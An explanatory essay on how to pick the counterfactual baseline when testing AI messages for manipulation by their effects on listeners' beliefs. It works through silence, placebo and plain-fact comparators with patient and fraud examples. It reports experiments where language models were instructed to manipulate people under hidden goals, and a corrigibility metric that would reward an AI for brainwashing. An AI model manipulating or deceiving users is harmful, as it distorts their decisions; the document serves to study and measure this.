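# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for effect-based definitions of manipulation

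## Setting up the comparison

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe or choose. Most writers distinguish it from coercion, which takes options away, and from rational persuasion, which works through reasons and evidence. They agree less about what sets it apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts describe it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. These accounts concern how the influence works or what the speaker intends. Under an effect-based definition, a message is manipulative because of what it does to the listener's beliefs or choices, whatever the speaker intended.

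A message's effect is the difference between the listener's state after it and the state they would have been in otherwise, and only the first can be observed. Suppose a patient talks to an AI assistant and becomes convinced that an operation is worth having. To measure the assistant's effect, a tester has to compare this belief with what the patient would have believed under some alternative condition, called the baseline. In that condition, the assistant might say nothing, pass on a neutral leaflet, supply every relevant fact, or leave the patient to think the matter through, informed and unhurried. The same message can count as manipulative against one baseline but not another, so the choice of baseline partly determines what counts as manipulation.

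Legislators have already written a comparison of this kind into law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act as a ban on certain techniques that have "the objective or effect" of materially distorting behaviour and that lead people to "a decision they would not otherwise have made". The ban does not require human intent to deceive. It is only partly effect-based, since it also requires a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique and a reasonable likelihood of significant harm. But it does depend on a counterfactual, and the quoted phrase does not specify what the technique should be compared with.

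### Why judge by effects

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing notions of AI manipulation by four components: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if influencing people raises the reward the system receives in training. Intent is present if an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They discuss harm using a counterfactual proposal, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

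An effect-based test keeps the counterfactual from the harm component and drops the rest. Incentives are the easiest to drop because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a system may never act on an incentive it has, and an untrained system with random settings could manipulate somebody by luck. Covertness is more contested. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably required, because someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. The philosopher Christian Tarsney disagrees in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), pointing out that advertising and political messages can manipulate people who are fully aware of what is going on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU's ban similarly covers subliminal techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist.

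Intent is the component people miss most when a definition leaves it out, and the hardest to establish. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure it. The formal definitions they review depend on what the system expects and values, and nobody can directly observe either in a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). Tarsney adds that with other humans we can draw on introspection and long shared experience of one another, but neither helps much with language models. More recently, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the beliefs of language models as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals. An experimenter who alters the scenario to find out what a model believes may change the belief, or may only prompt the model to play a part.

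Tarsney has a second reason, which would hold even if we could read a system's internal states perfectly. A system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous regardless of what is happening inside it.

Checking messages for false statements would let a tester avoid mental states with less effort, but it misses too much. In Tarsney's example, a news channel reports an endless series of real crimes by members of one group and leaves viewers with a false idea of how criminal the group is. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about actual recent crashes. Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, add that omissions are often unavoidable, because nobody can tell the whole truth about anything complicated, and that a technically false statement can bring a listener with a mistaken starting belief closer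 to the truth.

In *Truth and Deception*, the economists Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) build this separation into a model of a sender who faces two penalties. One grows with the gap between the message and what the shared language prescribes. The other grows with the gap between the receiver's resulting belief and the sender's own estimate, which is the only gap that matters for an effect-based test. A boast that everyone discounts incurs the first penalty but misleads nobody, while a literally true report can mislead a receiver who expects boasting and marks it down.

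Leaving intent out risks making the definition too broad, as Carroll and colleagues concede. A system that tries random actions during training may once do something covert and harmful, and it seems wrong to class this accident with a settled habit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts a behavioural definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to establish whether deception explains why a model selected its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* goes further and holds that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead. These objections matter most when the aim is to explain a system's behaviour or predict it in an untested situation, and much less when the aim is to find out whether listeners came away worse informed. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) takes a middle position. It sets intentions aside and looks at the effects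 of signals on the receiver, but still requires that the false belief benefit the system.

A test of effects also misses failed attempts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured tactics and effects separately in experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. In the conversations about public policy, a model instructed to use manipulative tactics used at least one in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many participants shifted their beliefs or agreed to act. A count of tactics would therefore have been a poor guide to the effects, and measuring only the effects would have missed that one version used manipulative tactics much more often.

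### Three forms of test

A listener's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The distance between two beliefs, written D, measures how far apart they are. For a single claim, the simplest measure is the absolute difference between the two credences, so 0.40 and 0.85 are 0.45 apart. Other measures exist, and the choice of measure can change which of two beliefs is closer to a third.

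A change test flags a message when it moves the listener far from the baseline belief:

$$D(\text{after},\ \text{baseline}) > \text{threshold}$$

Measuring how far a listener moves from a baseline requires only one baseline and a threshold for how much movement is too much. The measure doesn't account for where the listener ends up, so a good lesson and a successful fraud can get the same score. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of a similar measure in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*.

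A direction test adds a target belief. It flags a message when it leaves the listener further from the target than they would otherwise have been:

$$D(\text{after},\ \text{target}) > D(\text{without the message},\ \text{target})$$

Tarsney's own definition has this form, and its target is the belief the listener would endorse on informed reflection. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to rewards instead of distances. Under their definition, the speaker has deceived the listener if the listener would have received more reward by never meeting the speaker.

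A shortfall test asks more of the speaker. It flags a message when some other message would have left the listener closer to the target:

$$D(\text{after},\ \text{target}) > D(\text{after the best available message},\ \text{target})$$

The idea comes from the economist Joel Sobel, whose *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) defines a message as deceptive if another feasible message would have led to beliefs nearer the truth. The formal condition is stricter than a comparison of distances, because the worse belief has to be a blend of the better one and a belief that rules out the true answer. For a yes-or-no question the two are equivalent. The listener's earlier belief is not a special baseline. Silence is treated like any other message, so it is deceptive if a helpful message was available. This is less harsh than it sounds, because Sobel proves that a speaker with a finite set of messages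 always has a way to avoid deceiving, and that a listener who ignores every message cannot be deceived. Sobel measures accuracy against what the speaker knows, so the definition still depends on the speaker's knowledge, though not on the speaker's motives.

Silence and a neutral message usually serve as starting points in these formulas, and full information and ideal deliberation serve as targets. If a tester instead uses the silence belief as both the starting point and the target of a direction test, the distance without the message is zero, so any movement counts as manipulation. If a tester runs a change test against the full-information belief, the test attributes to the message errors that the listener already had. For example, suppose the facts support a claim at 0.70, and a message moves a listener from 0.10 to 0.40. The message has halved the error, but the listener is still 0.30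 from the baseline, so a threshold of 0.25 would flag it. A test meant to separate misleading from informing therefore tends to need both a starting point and a target. For this reason, the evaluation that Tarsney sketches measures three things: people's beliefs without the system's output, their beliefs after it, and the beliefs they endorse under the best available approximation to informed reflection.

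### A patient and an operation

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a surgeon who exploits this effect is manipulating the patient. Suppose an assistant sends a patient a message that leads with the survival rate and leaves out the long recovery, though every sentence in it is true.

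The claim at issue is that the operation is worth having. The patient's credence in this claim would be 0.40 if the assistant said nothing, 0.50 after a neutral leaflet, and 0.70 with full information. It would be 0.60 after ideal deliberation, perhaps because the patient would give more weight to the weeks in bed. The assistant's message brings it to 0.85.

A change test finds a shift of 0.45 from silence and of 0.35 from the leaflet, so a tester with a threshold of 0.40 would flag the message against one and clear it against the other. The direction test depends on the target:

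| Starting point | Target | Distance without the message | Distance after the message | Direction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (0.40) | Full information (0.70) | 0.30 | 0.15 | Passes |
| Silence (0.40) | Ideal deliberation (0.60) | 0.20 | 0.25 | Flagged |
| Leaflet (0.50) | Full information (0.70) | 0.20 | 0.15 | Passes |
| Leaflet (0.50) | Ideal deliberation (0.60) | 0.10 | 0.25 | Flagged |

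In this case, the result of the direction test depends on the choice of target, even though the two targets are only 0.10 apart, and not on whether the patient starts from silence or from the leaflet. The pass against full information is also weaker than it looks, because any upward push from silence would pass, however crude. The patient starts 0.30 below the target of 0.70, so even a message that made them completely certain, at 1.00, would leave them no further from the target than before. Against the deliberated belief, a message that moves the patient above 0.80 fails.

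For the shortfall test, the tester needs to know what else the assistant could have sent. If the only alternatives were silence and the leaflet, the message at 0.85 passes against full information because it comes closest to that target (0.15 away, compared with 0.30 and 0.20). If the assistant could also have sent a fuller message that mentioned the recovery, that message would have brought the patient to 0.65, which is 0.05 from either target. The assistant's message would then fall short by 0.10 against full information and by 0.20 against ideal deliberation, so it would fail, as would the leaflet and silence.

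### What else the tester has to fix

Four further choices remain once the baseline is settled, and each can reverse a verdict.

One decision is whether to measure belief or choice. Suppose the patient consents to the operation at any credence of 0.55 or more. The patient refuses without the message but consents with it, as they would with full information or after ideal deliberation. Judged by choice, the message moved the patient towards both targets. Judged by credence, it overshot both and left the patient further than before from the credence they would reach after ideal deliberation. A change test on choices still flags the message, because the patient would have decided differently after silence. Choices also lack an obvious measure of distance, so Tarsney uses a ranking instead, counting a message as manipulative if it tends to make the listener pick an option that they would, on informed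 reflection, consider worse than the one they would have picked without it.

Real participants show the same split between belief and behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiments, on fictitious supplements, the experimental conditions differed significantly on both measures of belief but on neither measure of behaviour. In the finance experiments, the conditions differed on beliefs and on whether participants staked their own bonus money, but not on whether they asked to see an adviser. In a 2024 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 50 people rated how deceptive simulated conversations were. In a house-selling scenario, the ratings correlated more strongly with damage to the listener's beliefs (0.67) than with damage to the listener's outcome (0.34). A combination of the two reached 0.70.

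The tester also has to decide whether to judge one message or a whole policy, meaning the rule by which the system decides what to send to whom. Small nudges can each stay under a threshold but add up over a conversation, and a test that scores each message only against the belief held just before it may miss the cumulative effect. But a policy can also look harmless on average while misleading people badly in a few situations. By Sobel's strict standard, a strategy is deceptive if it produces a deceptive message in even one state of the world. Judging the policy partly addresses the worry about accidents, because a long record reveals habits and is barely affected by a fluke during training. This restores some of what was lost by dropping intent, without making any claim about the system's mind.

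Then there is the question of one listener or an average. Tarsney's definitions say that a message "tends to" move its addressee, which makes them claims about averages. An average can hide a great deal: if a message takes one patient 0.20 further from the target and brings another 0.20 closer, its mean effect is zero. Most experiments can deliver only averages, though, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. The average also belongs to a particular population. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US showed significant differences in outcome. (These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they concern how often people shifted or acted, and not strictly how much the AI moved them.)

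The last thing to settle is when to measure the effect. Akbulut and colleagues recorded beliefs and behaviour straight after the conversation, which is convenient and probably catches the effect near its peak. Suppose the patient's belief is at 0.85 on Monday and, after a talk with a sister who has had the same operation, at 0.65 on Friday. If silence would have left it at 0.40 on both days, the message fails the direction test against ideal deliberation on Monday and passes it on Friday. If the patient signed the consent form on Tuesday, Monday's figure is the one that matters. The silence figure could also change during the week, since the sister might have called anyway. The comparison therefore has to be with what the patient would have believed at the same moment, which a reading taken before the conversation only approximates.

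## Using silence as the baseline

Silence is the natural baseline for measuring what a speaker caused. Any mistakes the listener had already made, and anything they heard from friends in the meantime, are present whether the speaker talks or stays silent, so they cancel out of the comparison. Experimenters use the same comparison when they give one group a message and another group nothing. Silence is also nearly always an option for the speaker, so the test compares what they did with something they could have done.

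A change test that uses silence as its baseline also doesn't require the tester to decide what the listener ought to believe, so it can be applied to messages on questions with no agreed right answer, such as abortion or a tax rise. Using full information or ideal deliberation as the baseline requires someone to decide which facts are relevant or where good reflection would lead. With silence, the tester only has to predict what the listener would have thought without the message.

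The counterfactual definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss uses a similar comparison. Philosophers call it the counterfactual comparative account, as in Hanna's *Harm* (2015). LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which presents a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, describes counterfactual accounts as the dominant ones. If we ask whether the message left the listener further from the truth, instead of worse off, the account becomes a direction test with silence as its baseline, and several of the standard objections to the account also apply to the test.

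### Belief before the message and belief without it

To isolate the speaker's effect, the baseline must be what the listener would have believed by now without the message. People often confuse this with what the listener believed before the message. Suppose a patient's credence that an operation is worth having is 0.40 in March. Their pain gets worse through the spring, and without any assistant their credence would reach 0.60 by June. If they talk to an assistant for weeks and end up at 0.60, a before-and-after comparison shows a rise of 0.20, though the assistant contributed nothing. If they are still at 0.40 in June, the comparison shows no change, though the assistant has kept their credence 0.20 lower than it would have been.

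According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that you can deceive a person by causing them to keep a false belief which, "but for the act", they would have lost or given up. For example, an investor is about to discover a fraud when a reassuring letter arrives. The investor believes the same thing before and after reading it, so the letter's effect shows up only in comparison with what the investor would have found out without it.

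Carroll and colleagues reject the initial state as a baseline because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of these changes are good, such as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. They point to work that instead estimates people's "natural shifts", or how their preferences would have developed without the recommender.

The tester can find out each person's belief before the message by asking, which is a great practical advantage. For the belief without the message, a control group gives only an average, which can hide who was misled. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show the same problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, so survival rates cannot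 distinguish them. But the first treatment kills nobody, while 10% of patients given the second die from it when they would otherwise have lived.

Two explanations could each leave 80% of readers with the right answer, when half would have found it unaided. Yet one of the explanations might mislead a tenth of its readers who would have been right on their own. To detect this, a tester needs a model of how individual readers respond, as well as the averages from a trial.

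The tester also has to decide how long the imagined silence lasts. A silence of a few minutes is easy to picture, but over several years people would replace an assistant that never answered, and the baseline would include the replacement's influence. If the replacement would have manipulated them, a system trained to stay close to the baseline would have an incentive to reproduce that manipulation.

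One remedy is to shorten the silence. The tester imagines a machine that works normally except for a tiny chance each minute of freezing for that minute, and asks what the person would believe if it froze now. This keeps the silent world close to the real one, but it can miss gradual manipulation, as can scoring messages one at a time.

### Teaching and protection

With silence as the baseline, a change test still cannot tell a good lesson from a fraud. Researchers ran into a severe form of this problem while trying to define corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. One formal proposal compares the values a person is likely to have under the AI's policy with those they would have under a "null policy", in which the AI does nothing. It scores the similarity of the two from 1 (identical) to 0 (no overlap), and a lower score counts as more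 manipulation. (Designers of penalties for an AI's side effects have used similar inaction baselines.)

The proposal included an objection to its own approach. An AI that has to keep this score high has a reason to avoid even a conversation about the history of philosophy, because the conversation might change someone's values in ways they would welcome on reflection. It might also have a reason to brainwash people into unlearning whatever its help had taught them.

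The null-policy comparison also forbids the AI from protecting people against other manipulators, and the same problem arises for beliefs. Suppose a fraudster is about to phone a pensioner and claim that thieves are emptying the pensioner's bank account. The pensioner's credence in this claim is 0.05, and the call would raise it to 0.80. An assistant warns the pensioner, so the credence stays at 0.05 after the call. The silence baseline is 0.80, so a change test flags the warning for causing a difference of 0.75. If the assistant had stayed silent and let the fraud succeed, it would have scored zero.

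The score counts protection against the assistant even if the pensioner asked for it. Giving the pensioner tools for their own defence would also count against the assistant if the tools worked. In the extreme case, a system built to minimise the distance would deceive the pensioner itself whenever the fraudster would have succeeded without it. A one-minute silence reduces the problem for slower kinds of protection, which change little about what a person believes within the minute, but not for a warning that changes the person's mind at once.

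The simplest fix is to add a target and run a direction test. The claim about the bank account is false, so the target is 0, and the warning leaves the pensioner much closer to it than the call would have. Accurate lessons also pass. But the tester now needs to know what the listener ought to believe, which using silence as the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary. That requirement is easy to meet when the question is whether thieves are emptying an account, but it may be too hard to meet on a question about abortion or a tax rise.

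Another repair treats a request as permission for a certain amount of influence. Someone who asks for philosophy lessons has accepted roughly as much change as such lessons usually cause, and the test flags only change beyond that. This requires estimating the usual amount. The test also limits how much the listener changes but doesn't restrict the means, so a system could pass it while using a propagandist's material. A related proposal subtracts the part of the change caused by the information in the message, which requires a predictor that can separate that part from the rest.

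A third response keeps the comparison with an inactive AI but measures the person's prospects instead of their beliefs. Under a condition called non-obstruction, switching the AI on must not leave the person less able to achieve any goal in a chosen set:

$$V_P(\text{on}) \geq V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in the set}$$

Here V is how well the person can expect to do if they pursue the goal P, given their own abilities and the AI's behaviour. Lessons and warnings pass if they leave people better able to get what they want. But if an AI helps people choose shoes and everyone ends up with blue ones whatever they wanted at the start, it has obstructed most of the preferences they might have had.

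The tester doesn't have to know which goal a particular person has, but does have to choose a set of goals and forecast how well people would pursue ones they don't hold. The set would presumably exclude goals such as torturing someone. Because the condition concerns prospects, a false belief will pass if it doesn't make the listener less likely to achieve any goal in the set.

### Errors left in place

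When silence is the baseline, a speaker who says nothing always scores zero for manipulation, whatever they know, because the two conditions being compared are the same. A speaker who says only irrelevant things scores close to zero. Suppose a patient believes that recovery from an operation takes a weekend, when it takes two months. An assistant knows this and answers the patient's questions about parking and fasting, but never mentions recovery. The patient is as mistaken as they would have been without the assistant, so the assistant's score is zero.

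On Chisholm and Feehan's account, a deceived person may gain a false belief, keep one, lose a true belief or fail to gain one. The deceiver may cause any of these results or merely allow it, which makes eight varieties of deception. The silence baseline can detect the four that the speaker causes, but not the four that the speaker merely allows, which Chisholm and Feehan would call deception by omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of such an omission, in which you let someone believe a news report that your chief executive resigned for health reasons when you know that the company forced the executive out.

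One objection to so broad a definition is that ignorance differs from error. A person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia does not thereby mistakenly believe it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan themselves admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. But this objection applies to people who merely lack a true belief, and the patient has a false one. Anyone defending the zero score would have to argue that allowing a false belief to continue is never deception, even when the speaker's job is to inform.

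The same difficulty arises for harm. Richens and colleagues discuss an example in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Alice has harmed him, though she seems only to have failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm against a default action chosen for each case, and conclude that no single default suits every situation. Alice has no obligation to give Bob clubs, so the default is that she doesn't, and the harm is zero. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him.

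A tester could handle the patient's case in the same way. For an assistant whose job is to answer questions about parking, saying nothing about the recovery is a fair default. If a hospital uses the assistant to prepare people for surgery, the default is what a competent adviser would have told the patient. The drawback is that the result depends on what the speaker owed the listener as well as on what the speaker caused, and the parties may disagree about what was owed.

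Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe such a disagreement in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. An AI system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with a diagnosis by a human, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than humans overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under the policy of using it. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a dispute about the right default, and they see their definition's ability to represent it as a strength. A tester would still need someone to choose the default, preferably before seeing the results.

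### When someone else would have told the same lie

Suppose an assistant falsely tells a patient that a supplement works as well as the operation, raising the patient's credence in that claim from 0.10 to 0.80. If the assistant had said nothing, a salesman would have called that afternoon and told the same lie with the same success. The patient's credence would have been 0.80 by evening either way, so the assistant's effect measured against silence is zero. The salesman never called, so he had no effect either. Under this test, nobody manipulated the patient, even though the patient was misled. Many sources repeat common falsehoods, so a company could defend each of several chatbots by arguing that the others would have told the same lie.

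Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the version that Richens and colleagues use, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have robbed him of them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that Alice didn't harm him. According to *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), many regard pre-emption as the most important challenge to the counterfactual account.

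A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring early, before the salesman would have called. This works well in a laboratory, where nobody else is about to speak to the control group. It fails if the salesman would have called at the same moment, or if the belief that matters is the one the patient holds that evening.

Richens and colleagues instead hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed. She robbed nobody, so they ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob either. Bob would still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him. In the patient's case, the salesman was actually silent, so the tester keeps him silent in the comparison. The patient would then have stayed at 0.10, and the assistant's effect is 0.70.

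The tester can clear an assistant that blocks a fraudster's call to the pensioner in the same way. If the tester holds fixed that no call got through, the pensioner's belief is the same with and without the assistant. But the assistant then gets no credit for protecting the pensioner. If it warns the pensioner and the call gets through, the change test still flags the warning.

The tester also can't apply the move automatically, as Richens and colleagues show with two cases. In one, Eve is about to steal $2 from Bob, but Alice steals $1 first, making Eve's theft impossible. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who has no other way to help, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting, yet the two cases have the same causal model with different labels. Alice harms Bob in both cases if the tester holds Eve's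 behaviour fixed, and in neither if the tester lets Eve act as she would have done if Alice had not acted. Richens and colleagues conclude that whoever asks the question has to choose which harm they mean.

The same pair of cases can be constructed with messages. A rival is about to tell the patient a serious lie, and the assistant tells a milder one first. It may do so to sell its own product, or because nothing else would keep the patient from believing the worse lie. The effects on the patient can be identical in both cases. If the verdicts should differ, it must be because of the assistant's purpose, which an effect-based test leaves out.

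Beckers and colleagues use a more general definition of causation. An action, rather than a given alternative, causes an outcome if the alternative would have led to a different outcome with some set of other facts held as they actually were. The tester can therefore handle pre-emption without naming in advance which other speaker to hold fixed. In their example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there, and the definition supports the intuition that the drone harmed the refugees.

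On Beckers and colleagues' account, causing a different outcome counts as harm only if that outcome is also worse than a default level. Richens and colleagues object to judging outcomes against a default, because someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner even though the winner is still rich. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the context, so in this case it could be the whole jackpot. For beliefs, the default would be some level of accuracy that the listener was entitled to, and choosing it means deciding what the listener ought to have believed.

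These repairs remain in dispute. Another strategy counts several events as harming a person together, even if none of them does so alone. *Plural harm* argues that the best-known version of this idea is fatally flawed, and *The preemption problem* concludes that none of the solutions it examines works. Wingårdh's paper, as LSE presents it, gives such objections less weight, arguing that they show only that counterfactual accounts go wrong in special cases. Pre-emption hardly matters when someone tests an obscure claim in a short experiment, but it matters a great deal when they test a rumour that the listener was bound to hear from somebody that week.

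### When silence is an answer

The discussion so far assumes that silence itself has no effect on the listener, but this assumption fails when the listener is waiting for a reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case in which a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

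Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether the operation carries any serious risk for someone with their condition. The patient's credence that it does is 0.30. They expect the assistant to mention a real risk nine times out of ten and never to invent one. If no answer comes, their credence should fall to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 1} \approx 0.04$$

Now suppose the risk is real, and the assistant plays it down in a reply that leaves the patient's credence at 0.20. If the question had gone unanswered, the patient's credence would have been 0.04, so the reply raised it by 0.16, towards the truth. If the patient had never asked, it would have been 0.30, so the reply lowered it by 0.10, away from the truth. A direction test therefore passes the reply under the first baseline and flags it under the second.

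The usual fix would be to define silence as the speaker's absence. The tester asks what the patient would have believed with no reason to expect an answer, for instance because they knew the service was down. A random outage carries no information about the operation, so the patient's estimate would have stayed at 0.30. This definition also catches some deception by omission. If the assistant ignores the question, it lowers the patient's estimate from 0.30 to 0.04, a measurable effect of 0.26. The definition still misses the patient who thinks recovery takes a weekend, if that patient never asked about recovery and expected to hear nothing.

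However, absence is harder to specify than silence. Once the patient has asked, the assistant can stay quiet, but it can no longer create a situation in which the patient expected no answer. A patient who knows that the service is down will also probably look for an answer elsewhere, perhaps by ringing the clinic, searching online or asking a relative who has had the operation. The tester can rule out these other sources, but then the baseline is a belief that the patient would probably never have held. Otherwise, the comparison is with whatever source the patient would have used.

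## Using a neutral message or the listener's usual source

A tester can use another message as the baseline instead of silence. Testers often call this message neutral, but they use the word for three different things: an unrelated message of the same length (a placebo), a plain statement of the same facts, and whatever source the listener would otherwise have used.

The assistant's message, which leads with the survival rate and leaves out the long recovery, brings the patient's credence that the operation is worth having to 0.85. Suppose a note about hospital parking would have brought it to 0.42, slightly above the 0.40 that would have followed silence, because any friendly note from the hospital is mildly reassuring. A plain list of the facts in the assistant's message would have brought it to 0.75. Without the assistant, though, the patient would have gone to an online forum full of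 enthusiasts for the operation and come away at 0.90.

| Comparator | Credence after it | Difference made by the assistant's message | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated message | 0.42 | +0.43 | What the message conveys and how, with the effect of mere attention removed |
| Same facts, plainly stated | 0.75 | +0.10 | The manner of presentation |
| Patient's usual source | 0.90 | −0.05 | The net effect of using this assistant |

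All of these differences are correct, even though one has the opposite sign from the others. Comparing the assistant with the neutral leaflet from the earlier example gives the net effect of using the assistant only if the patient would otherwise have read the leaflet.

### Unrelated messages

Medical researchers use a sugar pill to measure how much of a patient's improvement comes from the experience of treatment rather than the drug. Survey researchers use an unrelated message in a similar way, to account for what Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, call nonspecific effects, which come from incidental features of the experiment. For example, reading anything takes time and attention, and may bore people or change their mood. Porter and Velez reviewed published survey experiments and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently, with little evidence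 to guide them.

The choice of neutral text matters because it is hard to find one that has no bearing on the question. Porter and Velez had some participants read an argument that forgiving student loans would damage the economy and let students avoid their obligations, while others read a placebo. A placebo about rising rents might make readers more sympathetic to people in debt, which would exaggerate the argument's effect, while one about tax evasion might make them less sympathetic, which would understate it.

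When researchers don't know exactly which nonspecific effects the placebo should cancel, Porter and Velez advise averaging over many placebos, so that no single odd text can sway the result much. For two experiments with 2,975 participants, they generated 5,000 placebo texts with GPT-2, an early language model trained on more than a million news pages. Researchers still have to choose the source of the texts, and if news stories tend to be gloomy, the average imitation will be gloomy too. Some researchers on recommender systems take a similar approach and compare a system with one that picks items at random.

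If the message is a conversation, the placebo should be one too, which is why the control group in DeliberationBench, an evaluation of AI influence on opinions, chats about travel. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, recommend a placebo "when possible" and used one in an experiment with door-to-door canvassers. A placebo also helps there because only some people open the door, and they may differ from those who don't. A canvasser with an unrelated message meets the same sort of people, so the tester can compare those who opened the door in each group. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that only some people are willing to talk to.

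A placebo can also remove an effect that the tester cares about. Suppose a companion chatbot makes lonely patients feel looked after, which makes them more hopeful about everything, including the operation. A chat about travel with the same chatbot would also raise their hopes, so the comparison would leave out this part of the effect. A tester who suspects that the warmth is part of the manipulation also needs a silent group. The difference between the silent group and the placebo group measures the effect of the attention alone.

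Outside the laboratory, a placebo message is a poor baseline when the listener has asked a direct question. A patient who asks about the risks of surgery and is given directions to the car park will draw conclusions from the evasion, just as they might from silence.

### The same facts, plainly stated

If a plain version contains the same facts as the original message, any difference in their effects must come from the original's presentation, such as its order, emphasis, tone or appeals to guilt. The comparison is attractive to people who think of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, because the listener has the same evidence in both conditions.

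A message doesn't always have an obvious neutral version. "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die" report the same fact, and neither is more neutral. Giving both figures doesn't solve the problem, because one has to come first. A tester could write several neutral versions and average over them, as Porter and Velez do with placebos, but the result would still depend on who wrote the versions.

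The plain version also repeats the original's omissions. Tarsney's news channel, which continually reports real crimes by members of one group, would mislead its viewers almost as badly if it read the same reports in a flat voice. Measured against that version, the channel would have very little effect. The plain version of the assistant's message also leaves out the recovery, which is why it brings the patient to 0.75 when full information would bring them only to 0.70. To catch the omission, the tester would have to add the missing facts, which would make full information the comparator.

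### One-sided cards as a control

Experiments on chatbots sometimes compare a conversation with static text, and the text may itself be an attempt to persuade, as it was in nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants first gave their view, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a public policy, how to divide a sum between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two supplements to choose. About a third then spent at least five exchanges with a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had the hidden goal but, instead of those instructions, was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The rest read the static text by turning over information cards. Everyone then gave their view again.

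The researchers presented the cards as sources people might consult in real life: summaries of top search results for the policies, analysts' opinions for the funds, and reviews from focus groups for the supplements. But they chose cards that favoured one option, just as they told the models to argue for one side, so the experiments compare two ways of pushing people in a chosen direction.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't, and the ratio compares the odds after a conversation with the odds after the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the table below, "strengthened" covers participants who started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards that side's extreme. "Switched" covers those who started on the other side and crossed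 the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, hidden goal only | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
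| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |

After talking to the manipulative model, 59% of participants in health and 49% in finance strengthened their view. The odds ratios for strengthened views make the model look powerful in finance (4.76) and useless in health (1.04) because they compare it with the cards, which strengthened the views of 58% of their readers in health but only 17% in finance. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the finance ratio would have been about 0.71.

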